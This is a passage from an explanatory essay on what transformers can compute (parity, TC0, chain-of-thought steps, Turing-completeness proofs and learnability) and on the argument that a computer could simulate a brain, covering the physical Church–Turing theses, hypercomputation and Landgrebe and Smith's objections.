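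Soft attention gives every digit some weight, but in a long input each digit's weight is small. Suppose the scores in some layer always lie between 0 and 5. The most favoured position can then get at most *e*⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other, so its share in an input of a million digits is at most about 0.00015. Hahn proved that changing one digit changes the network's final numbers by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The network therefore has to give opposite answers to inputs that produce nearly the same final numbers, and its confidence falls to the level of guessing as inputs get longer. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, can get the right answer by flipping that state at every 1.

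However, a network can have low confidence and still give the right answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. Roughly, it averages the digits to find the fraction that are 1s, finds the position that same fraction of the way through the input, and checks whether that position's number is odd or even. The difference it relies on shrinks as the input grows, but Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales lists of numbers, to magnify the difference until the network was as confident as they liked.

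So the claim that transformers cannot compute parity is true with hard attention, but with ordinary attention, whether it is true depends on details such as how the network rescales its numbers. Hahn took transformers' success with natural language as a sign that models can approximate it well even if they are too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics.

### Constant depth and the class TC⁰

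Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find limits that hold despite such tricks. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains this choice by the similarity between the two. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which works on all positions at once, and a circuit is likewise a fixed arrangement of gates through which signals pass once. The gates here are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

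A problem is in the class TC⁰ if a family of such circuits, one for each input length, solves it with the same depth at every length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Parity is in TC⁰ because the "at least one, at least two" network above has two layers and *n* + 1 units for every *n*, and circuits of these gates can imitate it at constant depth. Equivalently, TC⁰ is the set of problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.

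William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision falls within TC⁰ if it answers straight after reading its input. Logarithmic precision means that the numbers inside the network can get longer, but only slowly, as the input grows. For an input of a million symbols, each number can have a small multiple of 20 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal attributed the limit to the parallel design that made transformers so successful, and they expected other massively scaled designs to have similar limits. Many processors can train such a network at once because few of its steps have to wait for one another.

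Some problems are probably too hard for a transformer that has to answer at once. Suppose someone puts five different objects under five cups, reads out a long list of swaps (second and fifth, first and third, and so on), and asks where each object ends up. Following the list one swap at a time is easy, but nobody knows how to find the answer in a fixed number of parallel rounds. If no such method exists, as most complexity theorists believe, then such a transformer will fail on long enough lists. The same goes for deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.

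The assumption in that argument remains unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that proving such limits without any such assumption, even for some versions of the transformer, would be a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

People have this limit too. Nobody can glance at a thousand digits and say whether the number of 1s is odd, or hear five hundred cup swaps in quick succession and name the final order. People do these tasks in steps, by counting the 1s or following the cups with a finger, so a fair comparison should let the machine take steps as well.

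### What written steps add

In the parity problem, a transformer that may write before it answers can process the input 1101 by writing "odd, even, even, odd", one word for each digit. Each word depends only on the previous word and one digit of the input. The word stays the same if the digit is 0 and changes if the digit is 1. A longer input requires more steps but doesn't make any step harder, and the written words carry the state from one step to the next.

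Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this works for every finite automaton, meaning any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input once from left to right. The five cups are an example, with 120 states for the 120 possible orders. They then extended the construction to Turing machines, with one written symbol for each step of the machine:

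1. Each symbol the model writes is a record of one step, giving the state the machine entered, what it wrote on the tape and which way it moved.
2. To find where the machine's head is now, the model uses attention to add up all the recorded moves.
3. To find what is on that square, it looks for the latest record made there. If there is none, the square still holds its original symbol or a blank.
4. It now knows the state and the scanned symbol, so it looks up the rule and writes the next record.

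For the adding machine of the first section, the first record would contain the new state, a blank and a move to the right. The model stores only the changes to the tape. Step 3 is awkward because attention produces averages, and an average over 40 records and an average over 90 have different denominators even when they represent the same square. Merrill and Sabharwal again used layer normalisation, which can rescale the two averages so that they are equal if and only if the squares are the same.

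How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length *n*.

| Steps allowed | For *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log *n*; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where these steps help |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Run any finite automaton, such as the one for the cups |
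| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000,000 for *n*³ | Exactly the class P, the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

There are limits from above as well. Write CoT(*t*) for the problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

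TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*),

where TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and SPACE(*s*) those it can solve with about *s* squares of tape. The right-hand side holds because a computer that imitates the transformer has to remember only what the transformer has written, plus a little working space. A model that writes *n* symbols cannot solve a problem that needs *n*² squares of memory.

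The guarantees on the left assume a somewhat idealised transformer, whose attention divides its weight equally among the top-scoring positions and whose layer normalisation is slightly generalised. The limits on the right hold without these changes. The steps don't have to be words, because the gain comes from doing them in sequence. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that runs its layers in a loop, without writing anything, can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

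As the last row of the table shows, a transformer allowed to write enough steps can solve every yes-or-no problem in P, which includes much of what people think of as exact reasoning. Some researchers still describe the limits of transformers as built in. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that written steps help only partly and "do not fully overcome the inherent bounds" of the design. This is right for short chains and may be right about reliability, but it is hard to reconcile with the result in the table as a claim about what the design can express.

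### Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete

If nobody limits the number of steps at all, the class grows from P to everything a Turing machine can compute. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved the first well-known theorem of this kind in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of course slides, first give it as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1", under the heading "too informal". Their careful version is that a transformer decoder with position embeddings, intermediate steps and average-hard attention can simulate a Turing machine. (Average-hard attention is the idealised form that Merrill and Sabharwal also used.)

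A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so a transformer that imitates one needs unlimited memory. The proofs differ mainly in where they put that memory.

The tape can be stored in the digits of a number. The fraction 0.1011, for example, can hold the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1, and dividing it by ten makes room for another symbol at the front. If fractions may have any number of digits, one number can hold a tape of any length. Earlier proofs for recurrent networks used this idea, and *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) extended their result to transformers by showing that they can imitate recurrent networks. Pérez and colleagues stored the history of the tape in the written steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal did later, but Pérez and colleagues labelled position *i* with the numbers *i*, 1/*i* and 1/*i*², which also take more and more digits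 to tell apart as *i* grows. *Big Bird* (2020), a paper on transformers for long texts, calls arbitrary precision an unrealistic but necessary assumption, since without it a transformer would be a bounded finite-state machine.

In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Li and Wang showed that neither the size of a transformer nor the precision of its numbers has to grow for it to simulate any Turing machine. They put the memory in the context window, the text that the model can read at once, which has to be as long as the tape that the Turing machine uses. A long computation that needs little memory therefore needs only a short window.

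### The case against these proofs

The neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour thinks all claims that transformers are Turing-complete are misleading. His blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023, later revised) reviews sixteen papers. By his count, five contain false claims of Turing-completeness, eight describe models that are Turing-complete but only superficially resemble transformers, and three contain no such claim, though readers might think they do. He doesn't object to proofs that need more and more digits, as long as the number of digits stays finite, because a programmer can always switch to longer numbers.

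Akhlaghpour had earlier gone further and written that it was easy to prove that transformers are not Turing-complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. He withdrew this claim because it assumed that a transformer has a built-in maximum length of text, when the same weights can in principle process text of any length. His correction leaves open the general question of whether transformers are Turing-complete, and it shows how an impossibility proof can fail because of one assumption about memory.

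Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, state the complaint more precisely. A system is Turing-complete in the usual sense if, for each computable function, one fixed version of the system computes it for inputs of every length. Most of the proofs instead supply a family of transformers, with a larger window or higher numerical precision for longer inputs, much like the parity networks at the start of this section, where every *n* needed a new network. By their count, every proof of this type, including Li and Wang's, lets the window grow, and most let the precision grow as well. They regard such theorems as useful for showing how many resources a task needs, but not as proofs that a deployed model is a universal computer.

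A deployed model has a fixed context window, so the system around it must select what the model sees when the text no longer fits. Cui and colleagues show that the method of selection greatly affects what the system can compute. If the system replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, as the compacting commands in some coding assistants do, it can remember only a fixed amount, however long it runs, and cannot check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers.

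Suppose instead that at each step the model reads a few symbols at the front of the text, the system adds the model's output to the back, and the front symbol drops off. The system can then do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the length of the input, even if the model reads only two symbols at a time. If the model can also read from and write to an outside memory without limit, the system is fully Turing-complete. The paper cautions against reading too much into this last kind of result, because any system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete, however poor the transformer inside it.

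Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. The value of 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes with each added 1, but with a fixed number of digits the labels for positions eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so the model cannot compute the right value for every length. The paper also proves that an agent built from such transformers, with a memory and simple tools that it calls in a loop, can carry out any Turing machine's computation.

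These are good reasons to distrust the slogan "transformers are Turing-complete", but poor reasons to think that transformers lack something people have. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so by the strict standard no laptop is Turing-complete, and a person without paper does worse than a laptop. A person with paper resembles the agent that Qiao and colleagues describe. If fixed memory meant that a machine could not really do arithmetic, it would mean that people could not either.

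Turing-completeness also doesn't guarantee speed. A model that writes 100 symbols a second would need almost three hours for the million steps in the fourth row of the table, and nearly four months for a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice. An ordinary program can search a network of a thousand streets in well under a second, which is one reason to give a language model tools.

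### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) argue that a transformer is mathematically a programmable computer, in response to the charge that language models only stitch likely phrases together. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the design rules out real computation. But a programmable computer does nothing useful until it has a program. Excel's formula language is Turing-complete, for example, but a blank spreadsheet can't translate French. A language model has to get its program from training.

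Parity shows how wide the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that recognise parity perfectly. Yet when researchers trained transformers on parity in the ordinary way, the networks failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 digits, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) report in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* Most of the universality proofs do not show that training can find the weights, and several of the papers acknowledge this. Pérez and colleagues state that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) proposed a stricter definition, under which a network counts as approximating a function only if it could also learn the function well from examples. A proof that no suitable weights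 exist also rules out finding them by training, but a proof that they exist does not guarantee that training will find them.

Models also have to handle longer problems than they saw in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a transformer that learns from short chains of thought will continue correctly on longer ones. They used an idealised learner that fits all the short examples and prefers simple solutions. They proved that, with the usual ways of marking positions and a fixed set of symbols, success on longer chains can be guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰. On any problem outside TC⁰, however long the training examples are, the learner will fail on some longer ones. In this setting, a model that must learn from short examples therefore loses the extra power that written steps gave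 in the table above.

Kraus and colleagues trace the problem to two operations that transformers do not learn to extend reliably: copying an arbitrary string, and finding the latest of several values recorded for the same thing. Step 3 of the Turing machine construction requires the second operation. The researchers found a workaround for each.

For the first problem, each square of the tape gets its own name, called a signpost, so the model can refer to a square without counting its way there. For the second, the model records changes instead of values. If a square starts at 0 and can hold only 0 or 1, its value is 1 whenever the record contains more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0. The model can then find the value by counting changes, without working out which entry came last. With both devices and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the idealised learner can learn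 to simulate any Turing machine and continue to do so at greater lengths. A real model has a limited window, so it needs only a limited supply of signposts.

They also trained small transformers with 25 million weights on strings of up to 30 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 60. On parity, writing out the steps in the ordinary way failed at the longer lengths, while a format based on changes worked up to 60 symbols. On a task like the five cups, models using signposts alone could handle strings about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. Including signposts in the prompt's examples also helped three openly available language models without retraining.

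The experiments are small, and the theorem concerns a learner that no laboratory uses. Still, the parity result is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from failed tests. When the same design was trained in the same way on a different style of working, it learned parity in a way that extended to longer strings, at least up to twice the length. Someone who had seen only the ordinary format could easily have concluded that transformers never learn to do this.

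## The argument that a computer can do whatever a brain does

Failed tests, and proofs about particular designs, leave open whether some other machine would succeed. The usual reason for thinking that some machine must be able to succeed comes from the brain. Brains hold conversations, prove theorems and recognise faces, and brains are physical objects. If a computer can simulate physical objects, it can simulate a brain, and the simulation ought to be able to do the same things. For a cognitive function X, the argument has four premises:

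1. People perform X.
2. They do so by physical processes alone.
3. A computer can simulate those processes as accurately as X requires.
4. Whatever produces the performance performs X.

The conclusion is that some computer can perform X.

Suppose that X is answering typed questions. The program would hold a description of the state of a person's brain and nerves, and the rules by which that state changes. Given a question, it would work out which signals the eyes would send on reading the words, update the state in small steps, find the signals that reached the fingers and turn them into letters. The programmer would not need a theory of what the question meant. Von Neumann had worried that some skills might have no description simpler than the wiring of the brain, but in this argument the programmer uses only a physical description of the brain.

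The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The premise that people perform X limits what the argument can establish. Nobody has shown that people can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so the argument gives no reason to think that a computer could. At most, it shows that a computer could judge whether programs stop as well as mathematicians do, and mathematicians make mistakes.

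The finite table of conversations already showed that some program could give a person's typed replies, but nobody could build that table. If computers can simulate brains with reasonable efficiency, a vastly smaller program could give the same replies.

### An immaterial mind

Descartes accepted that people use words sensibly but denied that any machine could, so he had to reject the premise that people do it by physical processes alone. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a universal instrument that works in every situation, so no machine could in practice have enough parts to reply sensibly to everything people might say to it. He inferred that the human mind must be something separate from the body, as substance dualists hold. Rapaport notes that almost nobody believes this now, though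 the philosopher Karl Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles still defended such a view in 1977.

Turing's universal machine can do new jobs without any new arrangement of parts, so the reason Descartes gave for limits on machines no longer holds. Language models now reply sensibly to most of what people type, which removes much of his evidence too.

To control speech, an immaterial mind would have to make some nerve cells fire when physics and chemistry predict that they will not, and nobody has found a cell that does this. Rapaport compares the belief in a separate mind with vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special spirit. Life does come from lifeless chemicals, although vitalists could not see how it could.

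Even if a soul controlled speech, computers might still be able to talk, because a program might be able to reproduce the soul's replies. For conversations of limited length, a program could certainly do so, because the finite table can contain the replies regardless of what produces them. Rejecting the premise about physical processes is therefore enough to reject the four-premise argument, but it does not show that a computer can never perform a cognitive function.

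Many modern critics accept this premise. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, call themselves strict materialists. They object to the premise that a computer can simulate the brain.

### Two theses with similar names

People often support the simulation premise by citing the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, which Church and Turing put forward in 1936, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method, in logic, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the answer in a finite number of steps. Long multiplication is an example.

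In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such calculations for a living, and Turing based his argument on what that person can do. A human computer can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, and has only a limited number of states of mind that matter to the calculation. A Turing machine can copy each of these features. The evidence for the thesis is very strong, partly because logicians have defined effective methods in many different ways and all the definitions cover the same functions.

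The simulation premise depends on a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, because a brain is a physical system rather than a clerk following written instructions. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir formulate this idea as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The thesis is about nature, so discoveries in physics could show that it is false.

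The philosopher Jack Copeland has long complained that people use the thesis about clerks to prove things about brains, and he gives examples in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that Turing's results meant a digital computer with enough memory and time could display any systematic pattern of responses. Copeland points out that Turing had proved the opposite. Answering 1 if a program eventually stops and 0 if it never does is a systematic pattern, but no Turing machine can produce it for every program.

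The philosopher John Searle, a famous critic of the idea that computers can understand, made the same mistake while granting his opponents a point. Searle (2002) thinks it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of a brain, and he cites "Church's thesis" as the reason. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who studies computation, found the mistake in an encyclopedia entry that he had written himself, as he admits in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

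*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) still shows this confusion when it says that nobody has shown that a machine more powerful than a Turing machine is physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The thesis is about what clerks can calculate, so it doesn't limit what other physical systems can do.

Copeland's objection shows that a proof of the simulation premise fails, but not that the premise is false. He regards it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

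The premise also differs from the view that the brain is a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not support that view either. A computer can simulate a storm although the storm is not computing anything, and it might likewise simulate a brain that does not work like a computer. In *We Aren’t Just Computers*, the computer scientist Hertzmann accepts that physical laws alone govern the world, but thinks that people who call us "just computers" overestimate how much we know about brains. The distinction answers part of his complaint, because the four-premise argument does not depend on calling us computers. However, our ignorance of brains does make it harder to say how accurate the simulation must be.

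Robin Gandy, whom *Zuse's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak) describes as Turing's only doctoral student, tried in 1980 to extend Turing's argument from clerks to machines. He assumed that a machine has discrete parts of a limited number of kinds, none smaller than a certain size, that no influence travels faster than a certain speed, and that each change depends only on what is nearby. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any such machine, even if all its parts work at once. Roughly, each part has a limited number of neighbours in a limited number of arrangements, so a finite table can list what happens in every case. A Turing machine can then go through the parts one by one and look up each change.

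According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Gandy's theorem does not apply to systems whose quantities vary continuously. Voltages in nerve cells appear to vary this way, so the theorem does not settle whether a computer can simulate a brain.

### How much the argument depends on

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates modest versions of the physical thesis from bold ones. Modest versions cover only systems that someone could use to compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, people must be able to read such a system's inputs and outputs without error, and a fixed rule, stated independently of the system, must specify the right output for each input. Users must also be able to choose the input and repeat the process. Finally, the system must be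 possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. Bold versions cover every physical process. Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" version about questions one can ask about a physical system.

| Thesis | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing | A Turing machine can carry out every effective method. | A method that a clerk could follow and a Turing machine could not |
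| Modest physical | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system can compute. | A usable device that reports correctly, for every program, whether it will stop |
| Bold physical | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. | A natural process that no program can approximate, even if it is useless for computing |
| Super-bold physical | A Turing machine can answer every question about the behaviour of any physical system. | A yes-or-no question about a system's whole future that no program can answer |

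Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three physical theses is true. But the encyclopedia entry on physical systems calls the modest thesis plausible, since every computing device built so far computes only what a Turing machine can.

For some functions, the modest thesis is enough to reach the conclusion of the four-premise argument. Someone who reliably adds whatever numbers you give them meets the conditions for a physical computing system, so if the modest thesis is true, a Turing machine can do the same sums. In conversation, no independent rule fixes the right reply and people do not give the same reply every time, so the argument depends on the bold thesis, but only as applied to brains and only to the accuracy that conversation requires.

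The super-bold thesis could be false without affecting the argument. A program might predict where every planet will be at any given time, even if no program could determine whether the solar system will stay together forever. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine, for every material of a certain theoretical kind, whether it has a gap just above its lowest energy level. They admitted their model was artificial. Even if real materials behave like this, a simulated brain only has to produce the next reply, not answer questions about an unlimited future.

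### Continuous quantities and the wave equation

Computers approximate continuous processes by taking small steps. Suppose a pulse raises the voltage of a nerve cell by 10 millivolts, and the extra voltage leaks away at a rate of one tenth of its value per millisecond. After 10 milliseconds, the exact amount left is 10/*e*, or about 3.679 millivolts. A program that updates the voltage once per millisecond, removing a tenth each time, gets 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.487. With ten updates per millisecond, each removing a hundredth, it gets 3.660, and with a hundred it gets 3.677. The program never reproduces the curve perfectly, but it can get as close as needed by taking smaller steps.

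Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine, which works in discrete steps, cannot perfectly simulate a system that varies continuously. The bold thesis therefore covers only simulation to a specified accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics are generally computable in this sense.

The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an exception in 1981 in the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, which describes sound, for example. They showed that a wave can start with a shape that a program can compute and later take a form that no program can compute. Their example relies on extremely fine ripples, which can change the steepness of the starting shape a good deal while hardly changing its height. A program may therefore be able to compute the starting heights but not the slopes, and the wave's later height depends partly on those slopes.

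The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whose response Copeland and Shagrir describe, thought that such a complicated starting shape would hardly arise naturally. He added that physicists never work to more than a few decimal places anyway. The equation also treats matter as smooth at every scale, but air consists of molecules and cannot carry ripples finer than the gaps between them. Pitowsky still thought the result was important because it showed that physical processes do not necessarily turn computable starting conditions into computable outcomes. Observing that nature obeys equations is therefore not enough to establish the bold thesis.

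### Hypercomputation

No program can simulate the process in the wave example. Other researchers have looked for hypercomputers, devices that would solve problems no Turing machine can solve.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network could do this if its weights could be arbitrary real numbers. A single weight can store infinitely many answers in its digits. Suppose its *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program eventually stops and 0 if it never does. A network that could read any digit of this weight could determine whether any given program stops. According to the encyclopedia entry on physical systems, nobody could build such a network, both because the weight would need unlimited precision and because whoever set it would already need to know the answers.

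Nerve cells are far too noisy for this. To read the thousandth binary digit, a network would have to detect a difference of one part in 2^1000, or about 10^301. If the strength of a connection varied by just 1 per cent from one signal to the next, the digits after about the seventh would have no reliable effect. A program that rounds each quantity well below the level of the noise therefore leaves out nothing that the brain could reliably use. The simulation might behave differently from the original at a given moment, but the original might also have behaved differently if the noise had been different.

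If the noise is truly random, it creates another problem for the bold thesis. Programs can be numbered one after another, but there are too many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s to number. So if a sequence is random and endless, almost certainly no program can produce it. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe permits both genuine randomness and infinite memory.

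This hardly matters for brains, because a person produces only a finite amount of behaviour in a lifetime, and a program can print any finite sequence. Randomness also does not let people perform tasks that computers cannot. A random process cannot be directed to answer a particular question, and a computer that needs randomness can use a random source.

Some uncomputable quantities would be useless even if they existed. *Hypercomputation*, a 2002 survey of the field, describes a hypothetical mineral rod whose length is an uncomputable number. No Turing machine could simulate measuring the rod ever more finely, but mathematicians could not use the measurements to solve their problems. A brain might likewise contain uncomputable quantities that do not affect how well a person reasons or talks.

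Another kind of hypercomputer would fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. An accelerating Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third and so on, so it finishes all of them within two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes 0, runs the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. If the digit is still 0 after two seconds, the program never stops.

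General relativity may permit something similar without any machine speeding up. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer can travel for an hour and reach a point where a computer's endless running time lies entirely in the past. The computer runs the program and sends the observer a signal if the program stops. István Németi and his colleagues suggested using a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and thought people might build such a machine one day.

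This design faces severe obstacles. The signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the receiver, the computer would need unlimited memory, and a machine that runs forever will almost certainly break down. Nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer could be built and would work reliably. Even a working one would refute only the general theses. It would not show that brains can do anything a computer can't, because brains don't use black holes to think.

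To refute the simulation premise, critics would have to find an uncomputable process in the brain whose effects are not lost in the brain's noise and that people need in order to perform X. Penrose believes that Gödel's theorem gives reason to expect such a process, but Copeland and Shagrir call his conjecture highly controversial.

An uncomputable process would also be hard to recognise from what people do. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), recent discussion of the physical thesis has turned to whether we could ever confirm that a system has more power than a Turing machine. Any finite list of answers, however impressive, could have come from some program, so evidence for an uncomputable process would have to come from a theory of how the brain works, not just from a record of its successes.

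### Why quantum mechanics affects speed

Quantum mechanics might give brains an advantage over ordinary computers in speed, but not in what they can compute. Physicists describe a particle that a measurement can find in either of two states with two numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each result. Two particles have four possible combinations of states, so they need four amplitudes, and *n* particles need 2^*n*. An ordinary computer can store approximations to these numbers, update them using the laws of physics, and pick a result at random with the right probabilities. Given enough time and memory, it can therefore compute everything that a quantum computer can.

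The difficulty is the number of amplitudes, which for 300 particles is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid storing them all, but no known method is fast in every case. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) explains that quantum computers and Turing machines can compute the same things, but that most researchers think quantum computers can compute some of them much faster.

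Thinking probably does not depend on delicate quantum states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, describes this mainstream view, which relies on a calculation that the physicist Max Tegmark published in 2000. He found that such states would last at most about 10^−13 seconds in a brain. The nerve cell processes that matter for thought take at least a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. If he is right, ordinary numerical methods are enough to simulate a brain. Otherwise, a Turing machine could still simulate one in principle, but a practical simulation might require a quantum computer.

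### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

In their essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct the physical argument in three steps. The brain is a finite physical system. Its state changes according to physical laws, which in quantum mechanics give a closed system the rule

*U*(*t*) = *e*^(−*iHt*/*ħ*).

Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy, *ħ* is a constant of nature, and *U*(*t*) turns the initial state into the state after time *t*. Finally, by Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections.

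They object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that modern physics' models of nature are very incomplete and, with small exceptions, suit only artificial or highly idealised settings. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, so the physical argument does not prove its conclusion either.

But physicists rely on other general principles that nobody has proved. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion to make the physical thesis an axiom of physics. The ban on perpetual motion likewise began as repeated experience before physicists turned it into the second law of thermodynamics. Calling the thesis an axiom adds no evidence for it, but the comparison is fair because physicists have simulated a great many systems on computers, and no proposal for a hypercomputer has yet proved workable.

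Defenders of an impossibility claim also gain little from the lack of a proof. To show that no program could do what a brain does, they need evidence that the principle is false for brains. Landgrebe and Smith offer none, and they say explicitly that they do not claim the behaviour of a complex system is uncomputable once someone knows its dynamics.

They next object that nobody can obtain this knowledge. The simulation would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings, with which the brain continuously exchanges energy and information. Storing one byte per particle would take 100 trillion terabytes, and storing the complete quantum state would take far more. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that we do not have such models and cannot measure the starting conditions.

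This would rule out copying a brain particle by particle. But, as with the finite table, a program can exist even if nobody can find it. Every book, for example, has a shortest program that prints it, though no general method can find that program. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport makes a similar reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book. He argues that they show only that a perfect model is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. He adds that a perfect model may not be needed.

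There is good reason to think that cognitive functions don't depend on the exact position of every particle in the brain. People keep their skills while their body temperature changes, their cells replace old molecules, and random noise affects every signal. If adding required such precision, nobody could add on two different days. Weather forecasters likewise don't need the positions of individual air molecules. The simulation premise requires only enough accuracy to reproduce the cognitive function. This must be much less than a full list of particles would provide, though nobody knows how much less.

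Landgrebe and Smith would reply that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working properly. They point out that psychoactive substances and neurological diseases impair people even when they disrupt only part of the system. This is evidence that the brain's chemistry matters, and a simulation that left out too much of it might well fail. But drugs work by affecting enormous numbers of molecules in similar ways, so their effects do not show that a simulation has to get each molecule right.

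Landgrebe and Smith's final objection applies even to an exact simulation of a brain. The simulation would follow only one trajectory, which is one of the many courses the brain's states might take. They hold that brains are non-ergodic, which means roughly that one trajectory can be a poor guide to the others. They conclude that the simulation would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

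If this objection were sound, it would also show that people cannot cope with new situations. Every person's brain also follows just one trajectory, and no brain contains a predictive model of everything that might happen to it. Yet people do cope with new situations, as Landgrebe and Smith themselves emphasise. A simulation would respond to new input at every step, as a brain does, so it would not be a recording.

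If someone asked a person and a simulation of that person what they thought of a film, one might say it was too long while the other praised the ending. The two conversations would then diverge, but both may be good. The simulation would fail to predict what the person said, but performing a cognitive function requires competent behaviour, not a copy of one brain's history.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon draws a related distinction. In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Simon (2023) says their case depends mainly on the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model complex dynamical systems. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, he argues that the case against emulating brains shifts between emulating a type of system and emulating one particular brain. He thinks one of the premises is false on either meaning.

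In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) responded to the papers in a journal issue about their book. They have not given up their position. In the 2026 essay, they write that it is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, because their claim is that nobody will ever obtain the relevant models. They could therefore accept that a suitable program exists and still predict that nobody will ever have it.

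Their objections succeed against one common argument, that engineers will eventually build human-level AI because the brain is physical. Even if this is possible in theory, it does not follow that it is possible in practice. The fact that the brain is physical does not provide the missing model or show that people can find one by other means, such as training.

### What the conclusion gives

The remaining premise is that whatever produces the performance performs X. This is true by definition if X is a function we describe by its inputs and outputs. For example, a device that reliably gives the right sums can add. The premise is much more controversial if X is something like understanding or enjoyment. Searle, for instance, accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that running the right program is enough for understanding.

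If all four premises are true, the conclusion is this:

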